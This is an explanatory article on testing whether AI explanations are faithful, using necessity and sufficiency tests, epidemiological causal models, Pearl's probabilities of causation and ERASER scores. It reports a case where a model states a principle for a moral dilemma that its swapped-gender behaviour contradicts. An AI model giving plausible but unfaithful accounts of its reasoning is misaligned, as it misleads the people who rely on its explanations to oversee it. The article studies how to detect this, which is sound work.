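# Sufficiency and Necessity as Tests of Faithful AI Explanations

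## What makes an explanation faithful, and two ways to test it

An explanation of an AI model's output is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output. Researchers check this with two tests. The necessity test changes the stated reason and checks whether the output changes too. The sufficiency test keeps the stated reason, changes other things, and checks whether the output stays the same. By 2019, researchers were already running both tests on classifiers, which sort text into categories. They now also run them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can write their own explanations. An explanation sometimes passes one test and fails the other, and much of the skill in using the tests is interpreting such results.

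A model's output is whatever it returns for an input, such as the label "hateful", a risk score from 1 to 5, or the answer to a sum. Explanations come in several forms. One is a highlight, which marks the input words that counted most. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as an example. If a model labels this review negative, a highlight might mark "boring". Highlights typically come from a separate technique that runs after the model has answered (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). One such technique deletes words one at a time and records how much the output changes.

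A language model can also name its own reasons. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) gave models a client profile with 18 fields and asked which of 13 financial advisors suited the client best. They also asked each model to list the three fields that most influenced its choice.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model works out a hypotenuse of 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to make models more accurate, but many people now read them as explanations. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way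 to interpret the model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either one without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows the real basis for it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since nothing in it would make the judge suspicious.

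An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because nicer-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

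The problem is harder with language models. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training on huge amounts of human writing, and then on human feedback, makes these models very good at producing explanations that sound right. But this training doesn't guarantee that the explanations are faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates what the model did and loses information, so a critic who searches long enough will find an input on which it does not match the model. It is more useful to know how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, than to know that such a mismatch exists.

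### Why reading an explanation is not enough

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because such judgement measures plausibility. They reason that anyone who could tell by reading whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car that stays on course kills four men and a car that swerves kills four women. The model chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. The principle is respectable, and a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation. But when the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve into the men,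 contrary to its stated principle.

They found the fault only because they ran the model a second time with one thing changed. Setting one factor to a chosen value and running the model again is called an intervention, an idea from the study of causation. As Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, setting one thing by hand should affect another if the first causes the second, but not if the two merely tend to occur together. Suppose most hateful messages in a collection contain both an insult and the name of a group. The classifier's past decisions will not reveal which of the two it responds to, but changing one and leaving the other alone can. Models suit this kind of experiment unusually well because a researcher can run the same input again with a single edit, which nobody can do with a patient or a judge.

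### The two tests

Balkır and colleagues point out that calling a word "important" to a classifier's decision could mean two different things. It could mean that if the word changes, the decision will change. Or it could mean that as long as the word stays, the decision will stay. Each reading gives a test:

- A factor is **necessary** for an output, in a given context, if changing it changes the output.
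- A factor is **sufficient** for an output, in a given context, if keeping it preserves the output when other things change.

One example is the sentence "I hate women", which a good hate-speech classifier should flag. The word "women" should be fairly necessary to that decision, because replacing it with "oranges" gives a sentence that is not hate speech. But the word should not be sufficient, because mentioning women is not in itself hateful.

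The same two ideas appear under other names in work on chains of thought. Barez and colleagues require each step of a chain to be causally relevant, which is a necessity test. They count a step as irrelevant if the model gives the same answer when the step is turned into its opposite. They also require the chain to be complete, disclosing all the relevant causes of the conclusion, which is closer to sufficiency.

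Two toy message filters show how the tests can give different results. The OR filter flags any message that contains a threat or a slur. The AND filter flags a message only if it contains both an insult and an identity term. An identity term is a word for a group of people, such as a religion or a nationality.

Suppose the OR filter receives a message that contains both a threat and a slur. The threat is not necessary for the flag, because the filter still flags the message for the slur when the threat is deleted. But the threat is sufficient, because the filter also flags the message when everything except the threat is deleted. The AND filter gives the opposite results for an insult in a message that also contains an identity term. The insult is necessary, because deleting it removes the flag, but it is not sufficient, because the filter does not flag the insult alone.

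| Filter | Item tested | After removing only this item | After keeping only this item | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Threat | Flag | Flag | No | Yes |
| OR | Slur | Flag | Flag | No | Yes |
| AND | Insult | No flag | No flag | Yes | No |
| AND | Identity term | No flag | No flag | Yes | No |

This pattern occurs because, when only two items matter, removing the threat produces the same edited message as keeping only the slur. If the filter still flags that message, a single run shows both that the threat was not necessary and that the slur is sufficient.

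Suppose each filter comes with a one-line explanation. The OR filter's explanation is "flagged because of the threat". The threat is enough for a flag under this rule, but the explanation fails the necessity test because the slur would still trigger the flag if the threat were removed (philosophers call this overdetermination). An auditor who tests only by removing parts of a message would mark the explanation as unfaithful. The AND filter's explanation is "flagged because of the identity term". It passes the necessity test, but anyone who relied on it would wrongly expect the filter to flag every message that mentions the group.

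Whether a feature is necessary or sufficient also depends on the particular message. If a message contains a threat but no slur, the threat is both necessary and sufficient under the same OR filter.

Real classifiers make both kinds of mistake that the toy filters illustrate. Balkır and colleagues found that the sufficiency and necessity scores for identity terms corresponded to different false alarms, which a single "importance" score would not distinguish. When an identity term is nearly sufficient for a classifier to flag a sentence, the classifier tends to flag harmless sentences such as "We are a group of" followed by the group's name. When the term is hardly necessary, the classifier tends to flag abuse aimed at objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower.

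Researchers who study the inside of neural networks run into the same asymmetry when they switch parts of a network between their activity on a normal input and their activity on a corrupted one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that when two parts are joined by an AND, corrupting either one changes the output, but restoring only one in a corrupted run has no effect. When they are joined by an OR, restoring either one recovers the output, but corrupting only one has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) warns that a search will miss at least one part of an AND if it restores parts one by one and discards any that seem to make no difference.

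With language models, these tests rarely give a clean yes or no. Pawar and colleagues repeat each intervention and report how often the output changes or stays the same, which gives each factor a necessity score (PN) and a sufficiency score (PS). The tests disagree outside toy examples too. In the advisor task, the two scores' rankings of the cited factors correlated only weakly, between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the model.

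### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure self-consistency, or whether "the LLM keeps its story straight", rather than faithfulness. A faithful explanation is supposed to reflect the process inside the model, but the tests only compare the model's outputs on specially designed inputs.

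Parcalabescu and Frank hold that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model might use entirely separate parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) to produce its answers and its explanations, and the two could still match on every input tried. A pass is also provisional, because an untried edit might expose a mismatch.

They back this up by running existing tests and a new measure of their own on 11 open models and five tasks. The results differ widely. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, between 1% and 65% of LLaMA 2-7b's explanations passed, depending on the test. Their own measure compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. This gets somewhat closer to the model's workings, but they class it as a self-consistency measure too.

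The spread of scores is harder to interpret. The tests check for different failures in different kinds of explanation, so they could disagree even if each measured a real part of faithfulness. Sun found that training a model to do better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness does not reliably improve its scores on others, and leans towards this reading.

The central objection still stands, though. Sun considers it unresolved whether current measures capture faithfulness, self-consistency or something narrower. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts Parcalabescu and Frank's distinction and treats interventions as "evidence, not proof".

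However, failing a test counts against an explanation only if the test matches the explanation's claim. The explanation that named the threat was right about the OR filter but still failed the necessity test.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared a behavioural test with an internal one on a small model, Qwen3-4B, which had to look up a series of made-up facts and write down each step. In the behavioural test, they rewrote a step in the text and let the model continue. In the internal test, they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activity at that step with activity from a run where the step had come out differently. The answer changed to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases under the behavioural test and 76.9% under the internal one. They recommend treating behavioural scores as upper bounds. That seems sensible,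 but some of the gap may come from the difference between the interventions, since the model can reread edited text but not swapped activity.

Other researchers are trying to fill gaps in the behavioural tests. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to build pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, and scores each measure by how often it rates the faithful one higher. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looks for signs that a model's report about its own behaviour shares an internal cause with that behaviour. It found some in a simple setting with one family of models, but so far the method can only tell groups of models apart, not individual ones.

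A behavioural test can identify what caused a change in output, even without information about the system's internals. If a researcher changes one part of an input, holds the rest fixed and sees the output reliably change, then that change caused the difference. Suppose a list of banned words and a neural network flag exactly the same messages. No behavioural test could tell these two filters apart, but a user whose posts keep disappearing wants to know which words are responsible, and the answer is the same for both.

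Pawar and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a set of testable claims about a model's behaviour, and don't claim to recover the model's internal reasoning. Such tests also work on models that outsiders can only query. For that reason, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) uses self-consistency checks to measure faithfulness.

Mayne and colleagues go further, with a working definition in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five other language models as the observers. The observers made between 11% and 37% fewer wrong predictions when they saw the explanations. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

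GPT-5.2's answer to the car dilemma was one of these. If repeated runs show that the model swerves whenever the genders are swapped, then a rule against active measures does not explain its choices, regardless of how the model works internally.

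## Deciding what causal claim a stated reason makes

A stated reason usually takes the form "because of A", and that phrase can make at least three different claims about an output:

- Without A, the output would have been different.
- A was enough to produce the output.
- A belonged to a set of factors that were enough together.

The necessity test checks the first claim and the sufficiency test checks the second. The third claim can be true even when A fails both tests. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has both a low income and high debts, and also refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy. One applicant has all three problems. Raising the income on the form wouldn't prevent the refusal, because the bankruptcy would still trigger it. Low income alone wouldn't trigger a refusal, and neither would high debts alone, but the two together would. "Refused because of low income" is therefore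 false on the first two readings and true on the third.

Epidemiologists faced this ambiguity decades ago, when they had to decide what it means to say that smoking caused one person's cancer. Their way of separating the claims also works for model outputs, as does most of their arithmetic.

### Causal pies

In 1976, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model of disease that his colleagues usually draw as a set of pies, each showing one complete way of getting the disease. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, call a whole pie a **sufficient cause**, meaning a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease. A set is minimal if removing any condition would make it insufficient. Each slice is a **component cause**. A component that appears in every pie is a **necessary cause**, since nobody can get the disease without it.

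*Assessing causality in epidemiology* uses tuberculosis as an example. The bacterium is a slice of every tuberculosis pie, but no pie consists of the bacterium alone. To simplify, suppose there are two pies. One contains the bacterium, heavy drinking and some unknown factors. The other contains the bacterium, overcrowded housing and other unknown factors. The bacterium is then a necessary cause but not a sufficient one. Heavy drinking is not necessary, because some people fall ill through overcrowding instead, and it is not sufficient, because it cannot cause tuberculosis without the bacterium. It is still a cause, and stopping it would prevent every case in which only the first pie was complete.

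Rothman and Greenland think most known causes of disease are like heavy drinking in this example. A doctor can prevent cases without knowing the whole pie, because removing any one slice stops that pie from causing disease. Similarly, an engineer can stop a model from making a particular error without knowing everything that contributes to it.

"Necessary" and "sufficient" have a wider scope here than in the two tests. A necessary cause of tuberculosis is present in every case of the disease, whereas the necessity test concerns one output in one context. Rothman and Greenland switch to the narrower sense when they define the cause of a single case as something without which the disease would not have occurred at that moment, if other conditions had stayed the same.

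### Mackie's INUS condition

Mackie (1965) gives an earlier, philosophical version of this idea in *Causes and Conditions*, using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire, and it was not sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Mackie calls the short circuit "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", or an INUS condition. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if P occurs exactly when "(A and X) or Y" is true, and neither A nor X is enough alone. In Rothman's terms, X is the rest of A's pie and Y is all the other pies.

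Mackie suggests that when people say "A caused P", they often also imply that no other sufficient condition was present, a requirement the pie model does not include. The fire experts, for example, would have checked for an overturned stove before blaming the wiring. On this stricter reading, "refused because of low income" is false for the applicant with the bankruptcy, even though low income was a slice of a complete pie. An auditor who adopts the third claim must therefore still decide whether it rules out rival causes. If it does, removing A should normally change the output, so the necessity test becomes relevant again.

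A condition can also guarantee a result without causing it. *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) gives the example of a sound that occurs only when someone blows a whistle. The sound guarantees that someone blew the whistle, but it did not cause the blowing. Such examples have long been a problem for theories that define causes through regular patterns, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) lists a related problem among the main reasons these theories declined. Such cases are a less serious problem for someone who tests a model by intervention.

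### Choosing a claim before testing

Most explanations don't specify which of the three claims they make. Pawar and colleagues asked models for the factors that "most influenced" an output. That wording fits both necessity and sufficiency, so they tested both.

The best guide is what someone will do with the explanation. The refused applicant wants to know what to change, and needs the first claim. A broker who wants to warn other clients with low incomes needs the second, because those clients will differ from this applicant in every other way. An engineer reconstructing the lender's rule needs the third, since the rule consists of sets. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) make a similar distinction between the first two claims, tying necessity to one specific event and sufficiency to the general tendency of one kind of event to produce another.

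A tester also has to decide what counts as a different output. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that a loan applicant probably cares more about why her credit score is below a threshold such as 700 than about why it has its exact value. Pawar and colleagues, who had models rate the risk of user prompts from 1 to 5, counted even a one-point move as a change. That suits a claim about the exact rating, but an operator who reviews only prompts rated 4 or 5 would want to know whether removing a factor moves the rating below 4.

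Deciding what a stated reason claims also requires settling its background, which Mackie calls the causal field. He notes that "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question. It could be about people in general, in which case the virus is a good answer, or about people already exposed to the virus, in which case the answer has to be something that differs among them. Claims of sufficiency depend heavily on this background. When Pawar and colleagues tested whether a single fact about a client was enough to produce a recommendation, they masked the other 17 facts but left the list of 13 advisors in place. No fact about a client could produce a recommendation without advisors to choose from, so their scores measure sufficiency given that list, as they acknowledge.

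### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

Even after a claim is settled, the shares of the outcome that each factor explains can add up to more than 100%. Suppose a disease has 100 cases. Fifty arise from A together with B, 30 from A together with C, and 20 from D alone. Removing A would prevent 80 cases, removing B 50, removing C 30, and removing D 20. These add up to 180% of the cases.

The sum is correct. It counts each of the 80 cases involving A twice, because each needed two factors and removing either would have prevented it. Rothman and Greenland get the same effect from made-up rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases per 100,000 person-years (the number of people multiplied by the years of observation). The rate would be 3 if they only drank and 4 if they only smoked. So smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%, and drinking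 accounts for 8, or 67%, which add up to 142%. Such sums have no upper limit, because a pie can have any number of slices.

The shares of an outcome attributable to different causes can add up to more than 100%, because a single case can have several causes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that up to 40% of cancer was attributable to people's jobs. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most of the 100%. Rothman and Greenland reject that reply, since a single cancer can be due to both smoking and asbestos. The 40% estimate might still have been too high, but the critics could not show this by subtracting the shares of other causes from 100%.

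The same mistake is easy to make with AI explanations, because some popular methods produce shares with a fixed total. Shapley values, for example, give each input feature a weight, and the weights plus a baseline add up to the model's prediction. Watson and colleagues show that a feature's weight is its average contribution to the sufficiency of a random group of features. A feature having 40% of the total weight does not imply that removing it would reverse 40% of the decisions, or that the other features could account for at most 60%.

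### When a case has two complete causes

Now suppose 10 of the 50 cases arising from A and B also involve D. Since D alone is enough to cause the illness, those 10 people would have become ill without A. Removing A would therefore prevent only 70 cases, although A still played a part in 80.

| Factor removed | Cases prevented, no overlap | Cases prevented, 10 A-and-B cases also contain D |
|---|---|---|
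| A | 80 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 30 |
| D | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 160 |

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, call the two numbers the excess fraction and the etiologic fraction. An **excess case** is one that would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. An **etiologic case** is one in which the exposure played a causal role, even if the person would have become ill later anyway. Every excess case is etiologic, but some etiologic cases are not excess cases. In the example, A's excess fraction is 70% and its etiologic fraction is 80%. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, explain the difference using pies. The 10 cases that are etiologic but not excess are people who became ill through a pie containing A and who also completed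 a pie without it before the study ended.

The gap can be much larger than 10 points. Greenland and Robins imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 cases would be normal. Six of the 24 cases occur in the last five years. One possibility is that the radiation caused 6 new cases and none of the other 18. Another is that it brought every soldier's leukaemia forward by five years. Without the radiation, the 6 latest cases would have fallen outside the 20-year period, but the radiation harmed all 24 men. The excess fraction is 25% under both possibilities, while the etiologic fraction is 25% under the first and 100% under the second. Telling them apart requires biological knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia, which neither a perfect comparison group nor more soldiers would provide.

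A necessity test on a model gives the equivalent of the excess fraction. It counts the outputs that would have changed without A, but misses those to which A contributed and which a backup cause would have produced anyway (philosophers call this preemption). A low score is therefore good evidence against the claim that the output would have been different without A, but only weak evidence against the claim that A contributed to it.

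How often backups interfere depends on the inputs. Gatto and Campbell work through a disease with two pies, one containing the exposure and one other component, and the other containing two different components. If 40% of people have each of the three components other than the exposure, independently of one another, 6.4% of exposed people complete both pies. If one of the second pie's components has a frequency of 60% instead, the figure rises to 9.6%. If the frequencies all stay at 40% but the pies share a component, it is 16%, because exposed people then need only two other components to complete both.

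Test sets for AI models can have a lot of this redundancy. Pawar and colleagues built each of their risky prompts from an ordinary request and three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt and a request for illegal advice. If either of two passages would have earned the same rating on its own, both would get low necessity scores, like the threat and the slur in the OR filter.

### Why a cause's strength depends on its partners

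In the first version of the example, A looks stronger than B only because some people had C. Removing A prevents 80 cases, while removing B prevents 50. If nobody had C, the 30 cases that arose from A and C would disappear, and A and B would each account for the same 50 cases, even though the disease mechanisms would be unchanged.

Rothman and Greenland conclude that biology determines which slices make up a pie, while the strength of any one slice depends on how common the other slices are in a population. They illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains would call the trait genetic, because only one strain develops it. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, would attribute the trait to diet. Each farmer is right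 about why the trait varies on their own farm, but the trait needs both the genes and the corn.

The same thing happens with the lender's model, whose rule never changes. If we lower the incomes on the forms of accepted applicants who have adequate incomes, the model will refuse those with high debts. A low income will look highly sufficient if 80% of these applicants have high debts, and hardly sufficient if 10% do. Bankruptcies affect necessity instead. Raising a low income reverses nearly all refusals of low-income applicants when few applicants have been bankrupt, but only a few of those refusals when most have.

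A factor looks more sufficient when its partners are common, and less necessary when its rivals are common. The AND and OR filters are the extreme cases, where the partner or the rival is always present. Greenland and Robins warn against treating attributable fractions as biological constants, because they describe a particular population under particular conditions. A necessity or sufficiency score likewise describes a model on a particular set of inputs, so an auditor who reports the score should also report the inputs.

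### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causation, turned the first two claims into probabilities in 1999. In his notation, x means that the cause is present and y that the outcome occurs, while x′ and y′ mean that they are absent. Tian and Pearl define three quantities:

- The **probability of necessity (PN)** is the chance that y would not have occurred without x, given that both x and y did occur.
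- The **probability of sufficiency (PS)** is the chance that y would have occurred with x, given that neither x nor y did occur.
- The **probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS)** is the chance that y would occur with x and would not occur without it.

PN and PS are about different groups. In the overlapping version of the 100 cases, 80 people had both A and the disease, and 70 of them would have stayed well without A, so A's PN is 70/80, or 0.875. A's PS, which concerns healthy people without A, can't be calculated from this example.

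All three are hard to calculate from ordinary data, because a person either has the cause or doesn't, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person otherwise. Two assumptions make the calculation possible.

**Exogeneity** means that people with the cause and people without it would respond to it in the same way on average. It fails when something else affects both who has the cause and who gets the outcome, which epidemiologists call confounding. Randomly assigning the cause ensures exogeneity. **Monotonicity** means that the cause never prevents the outcome for anyone who would otherwise have it.

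If both assumptions hold, then the three quantities depend only on P(y|x), the rate of the outcome among those with the cause, and P(y|x′), the rate among those without it:

- PNS = P(y|x) − P(y|x′)
- PN = [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x)
- PS = [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / [1 − P(y|x′)]

Suppose that 90% of people with the cause get the outcome and 60% of people without it do. Then PNS is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30, PN is 0.30/0.9 = 0.33 and PS is 0.30/0.4 = 0.75. Sorting 100 typical people by how they would respond shows why:

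| Type of person | Number | Outcome with the cause? | Outcome without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the outcome regardless | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Gets it only with the cause | 30 | Yes | No |
| Never gets it | 10 | No | No |

The cause makes a difference to 30 people in 100, which is the PNS. If all 100 had the cause, 90 would get the outcome, and the cause would be necessary for 30 of them. If none had it, 40 would avoid the outcome, and the cause would be sufficient to produce it in 30 of them. The cause looks weak on necessity (30 of 90) but strong on sufficiency (30 of 40) because the other 60 people would get the outcome with or without it.

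### Why epidemiologists often have to settle for bounds

Monotonicity is often doubtful. A drug that causes heart attacks in some patients may prevent them in others. In the example, the cause could protect up to 10 people in 100. If it protected 10, then 50 would get the outcome regardless, 40 only with the cause, and 10 only without it. The rates would still be 90% and 60%, so no experiment that gives each person a single treatment could distinguish this population from one in which the cause protects nobody.

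Tian and Pearl therefore derive upper and lower bounds. With exogeneity but not monotonicity, the data in the example allow a PNS between 0.30 and 0.40, a PN between 0.33 and 0.44, and a PS between 0.75 and 1. The lower bounds are the values that monotonicity would give. Courts have often used a version of the PN bound, holding a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubles the risk of harm. Without confounding, a doubled risk means PN is at least 0.5. Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative because PN can be above 0.5 even when the risk hasn't doubled.

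Bounds can be very informative when researchers combine different kinds of data. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit, a man chose to take a drug and died. Combining trial and observational data gives a PN of 1, with or without monotonicity, although the trial alone seems to favour the manufacturer. In the randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 people who received the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who didn't, so the drug seems to account for only 2 of the 16 deaths, a PN of 0.125. Among people who made their own choice, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. The 28 non-users who died already make up that number, so both users who died would have lived without the drug. PS remains uncertain, at between 0.002 and 0.031.

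Such neat results are rare, and Tian and Pearl admit they contrived the numbers. Researchers still work mostly with bounds. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models*, from 2025, trains models to predict the bounds for groups of people where there is too little data to calculate the bounds directly.

### What rerunning a model adds

Rerunning a model can remove the need for bounds. A tester can submit a loan application with a low income, then submit it again with a high income and everything else unchanged. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the two runs show its decision on that application at each income. By repeating this for 100 applications, the tester can count how many are of each type, including any that the model approves only when income is low. The tester doesn't need to assume exogeneity or monotonicity. The results apply only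 to those applications and to the replacement income that the tester chose.

Some scores called PN or PS measure something different from what Pearl defined. Pawar and colleagues' PN is close to Pearl's idea applied to one input. Their PS differs more from Pearl's because it starts with an input that already has the factor, while Pearl's starts with cases that lack both the factor and the outcome, and adds the factor.

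For the lender's model, the choice of definition can change the score considerably. Suppose that, among accepted applicants with adequate incomes, 30% have high debts. If all these applicants had low incomes instead, the model would refuse that 30%, so a low income has a PS of 0.30 in Pearl's sense. But if a tester keeps an applicant's low income and masks the debts and any bankruptcy, the model doesn't refuse the application, and the score is 0. Watson and colleagues use the same names for another pair of measures, which resemble precision and recall. PN and PS scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define them the same way.

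Random sampling removes some of the advantage of rerunning. Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt that existing faithfulness tests suit the explanations that language models write about themselves. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats a model's decision as a function of the prompt and hidden factors, including this randomness. When a tester edits the prompt and runs it again, the random draws usually change too.

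Tian and Pearl's method assumes that hidden conditions stay constant while the cause changes. They consider this assumption reasonable for a patient's genes, but not for quantum systems, which are inherently random. A model that samples its words is more like a quantum system in this respect.

Suppose, then, that the 90% and 60% describe a single prompt, which the model flags in 90% of runs with the factor and 60% of runs without it. The tester controls when the factor is present, so there is no confounding, but cannot see what the same random draws would have produced with the other version of the prompt. PN is once again between 0.33 and 0.44. A simple rerun score would be 0.40, because 40% of runs without the factor fail to reproduce the flag. That score equals Pearl's PN only if the random draws in the two runs are independent.

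Testers can reduce random variation in a model's answers by setting its temperature to 0, which makes it pick the most probable word each time. Pawar and colleagues do this and run each edited input three times. With three valid runs, a score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is enough to detect a large effect but not to distinguish 0.33 from 0.44. Someone with full control of a model can also use the same random numbers in both runs being compared. This makes the comparison repeatable, but the answer can still depend on how the software turns random numbers into words.

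Rerunning the unedited prompt as well is a simple safeguard. If a model flags a prompt in 90% of runs, about one rerun in ten will contradict an original flag even with no edit, so a factor with no effect would get a necessity score of about 0.10.

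## Removing the cited words and keeping only the cited words

When an explanation is a highlight, a tester can run both tests by editing the text. The tester deletes the highlighted words and runs the model again, then restores them, deletes everything else and reruns it. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built on earlier work to turn these two edits into a pair of scores, which researchers still use on today's language models. ERASER is a benchmark of seven collections of texts, such as film reviews, reports of medical trials, and factual claims paired with Wikipedia articles, in which people marked the passages that support the correct answer. DeYoung and colleagues call the highlighted words a **rationale**, whether a person or a program chose them.

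### The two ERASER scores

Both scores use the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the label it chose for the full text. If m(x) is the confidence on the full text x, and r is the rationale, then:

- **Comprehensiveness** = m(x) − m(x without r)
- **ERASER sufficiency score** = m(x) − m(r alone)

The label stays fixed throughout. If the model classified the full review as positive, all three numbers are probabilities of "positive", even if the model would classify one of the edited reviews as negative.

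Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both measure a drop in the model's confidence. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means confidence fell a lot without the rationale, while a low sufficiency score is good because it means confidence stayed about the same with the rationale alone. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means confidence rose when the model's supposed reasons were removed, which counts against the rationale.

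Suppose a classifier labels two film reviews positive, each with a confidence of 0.95:

| | Review 1 | Review 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the full text | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Confidence without the rationale | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Confidence on the rationale alone | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| ERASER sufficiency score (low is good) | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Is the rationale needed? | No | Yes |
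| Is the rationale enough? | Yes | No |

The first review might contain "superb" in one sentence and "a joy" in another, with only "superb" highlighted. Either phrase would be enough for the label, as with the threat and the slur in the OR filter. The second review might contain "never dull", with only "never" highlighted. Deleting "never" leaves an insult, but "never" alone gives almost no information about the film, so this case resembles the AND filter.

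DeYoung and colleagues designed comprehensiveness to check whether a rationale includes all the features the model needed. The 0.05 score is therefore a fair criticism of the first highlight, which left out "a joy", but not evidence that the model ignored "superb".

Removing the cited words can lower a model's confidence without changing its label. With two possible labels, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 would give a fairly high comprehensiveness of 0.40 but leave the label the same, so a tester should record the label as well as the score.

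### Explanations that score every word

Many techniques score every word instead of picking out a few. LIME, for example, makes many random edits to an input, records the model's answers, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model near that input, with the weights as the explanation. Attention weights, which a network uses internally to combine information from different words, can also serve as scores.

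To apply the two formulas, a tester has to choose how many of the top-scoring words to count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues' simplest answer is to use the average number of words that people marked in that dataset. Because any single cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they also compute each score for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. In a 200-word review, that means the top 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 words. This average is called the "area over the perturbation curve" (AOPC).

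They ran the same procedure with random word scores for comparison. These are the averaged results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another:

| Source of word scores | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency score | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
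| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best on both scores in both datasets. On e-SNLI, attention was slightly better than random on comprehensiveness and worse than random on sufficiency. On film reviews, attention was more plausible than LIME, since it agreed more closely with the words people had marked, but LIME had better faithfulness scores.

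### How human highlights score

People's highlights often serve as the gold standard for a good rationale. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, scored these highlights on both measures, using six datasets and four types of model. They reversed the sufficiency score by subtracting the drop in confidence from 1, so that higher is better for both. On their scale, the first review above scores 0.98 for sufficiency and the second 0.45.

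Human rationales often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models, comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. Sufficiency was worse for RoBERTa than for much simpler models on five of the six datasets, so the same rationale can score as less faithful when the model is more accurate.

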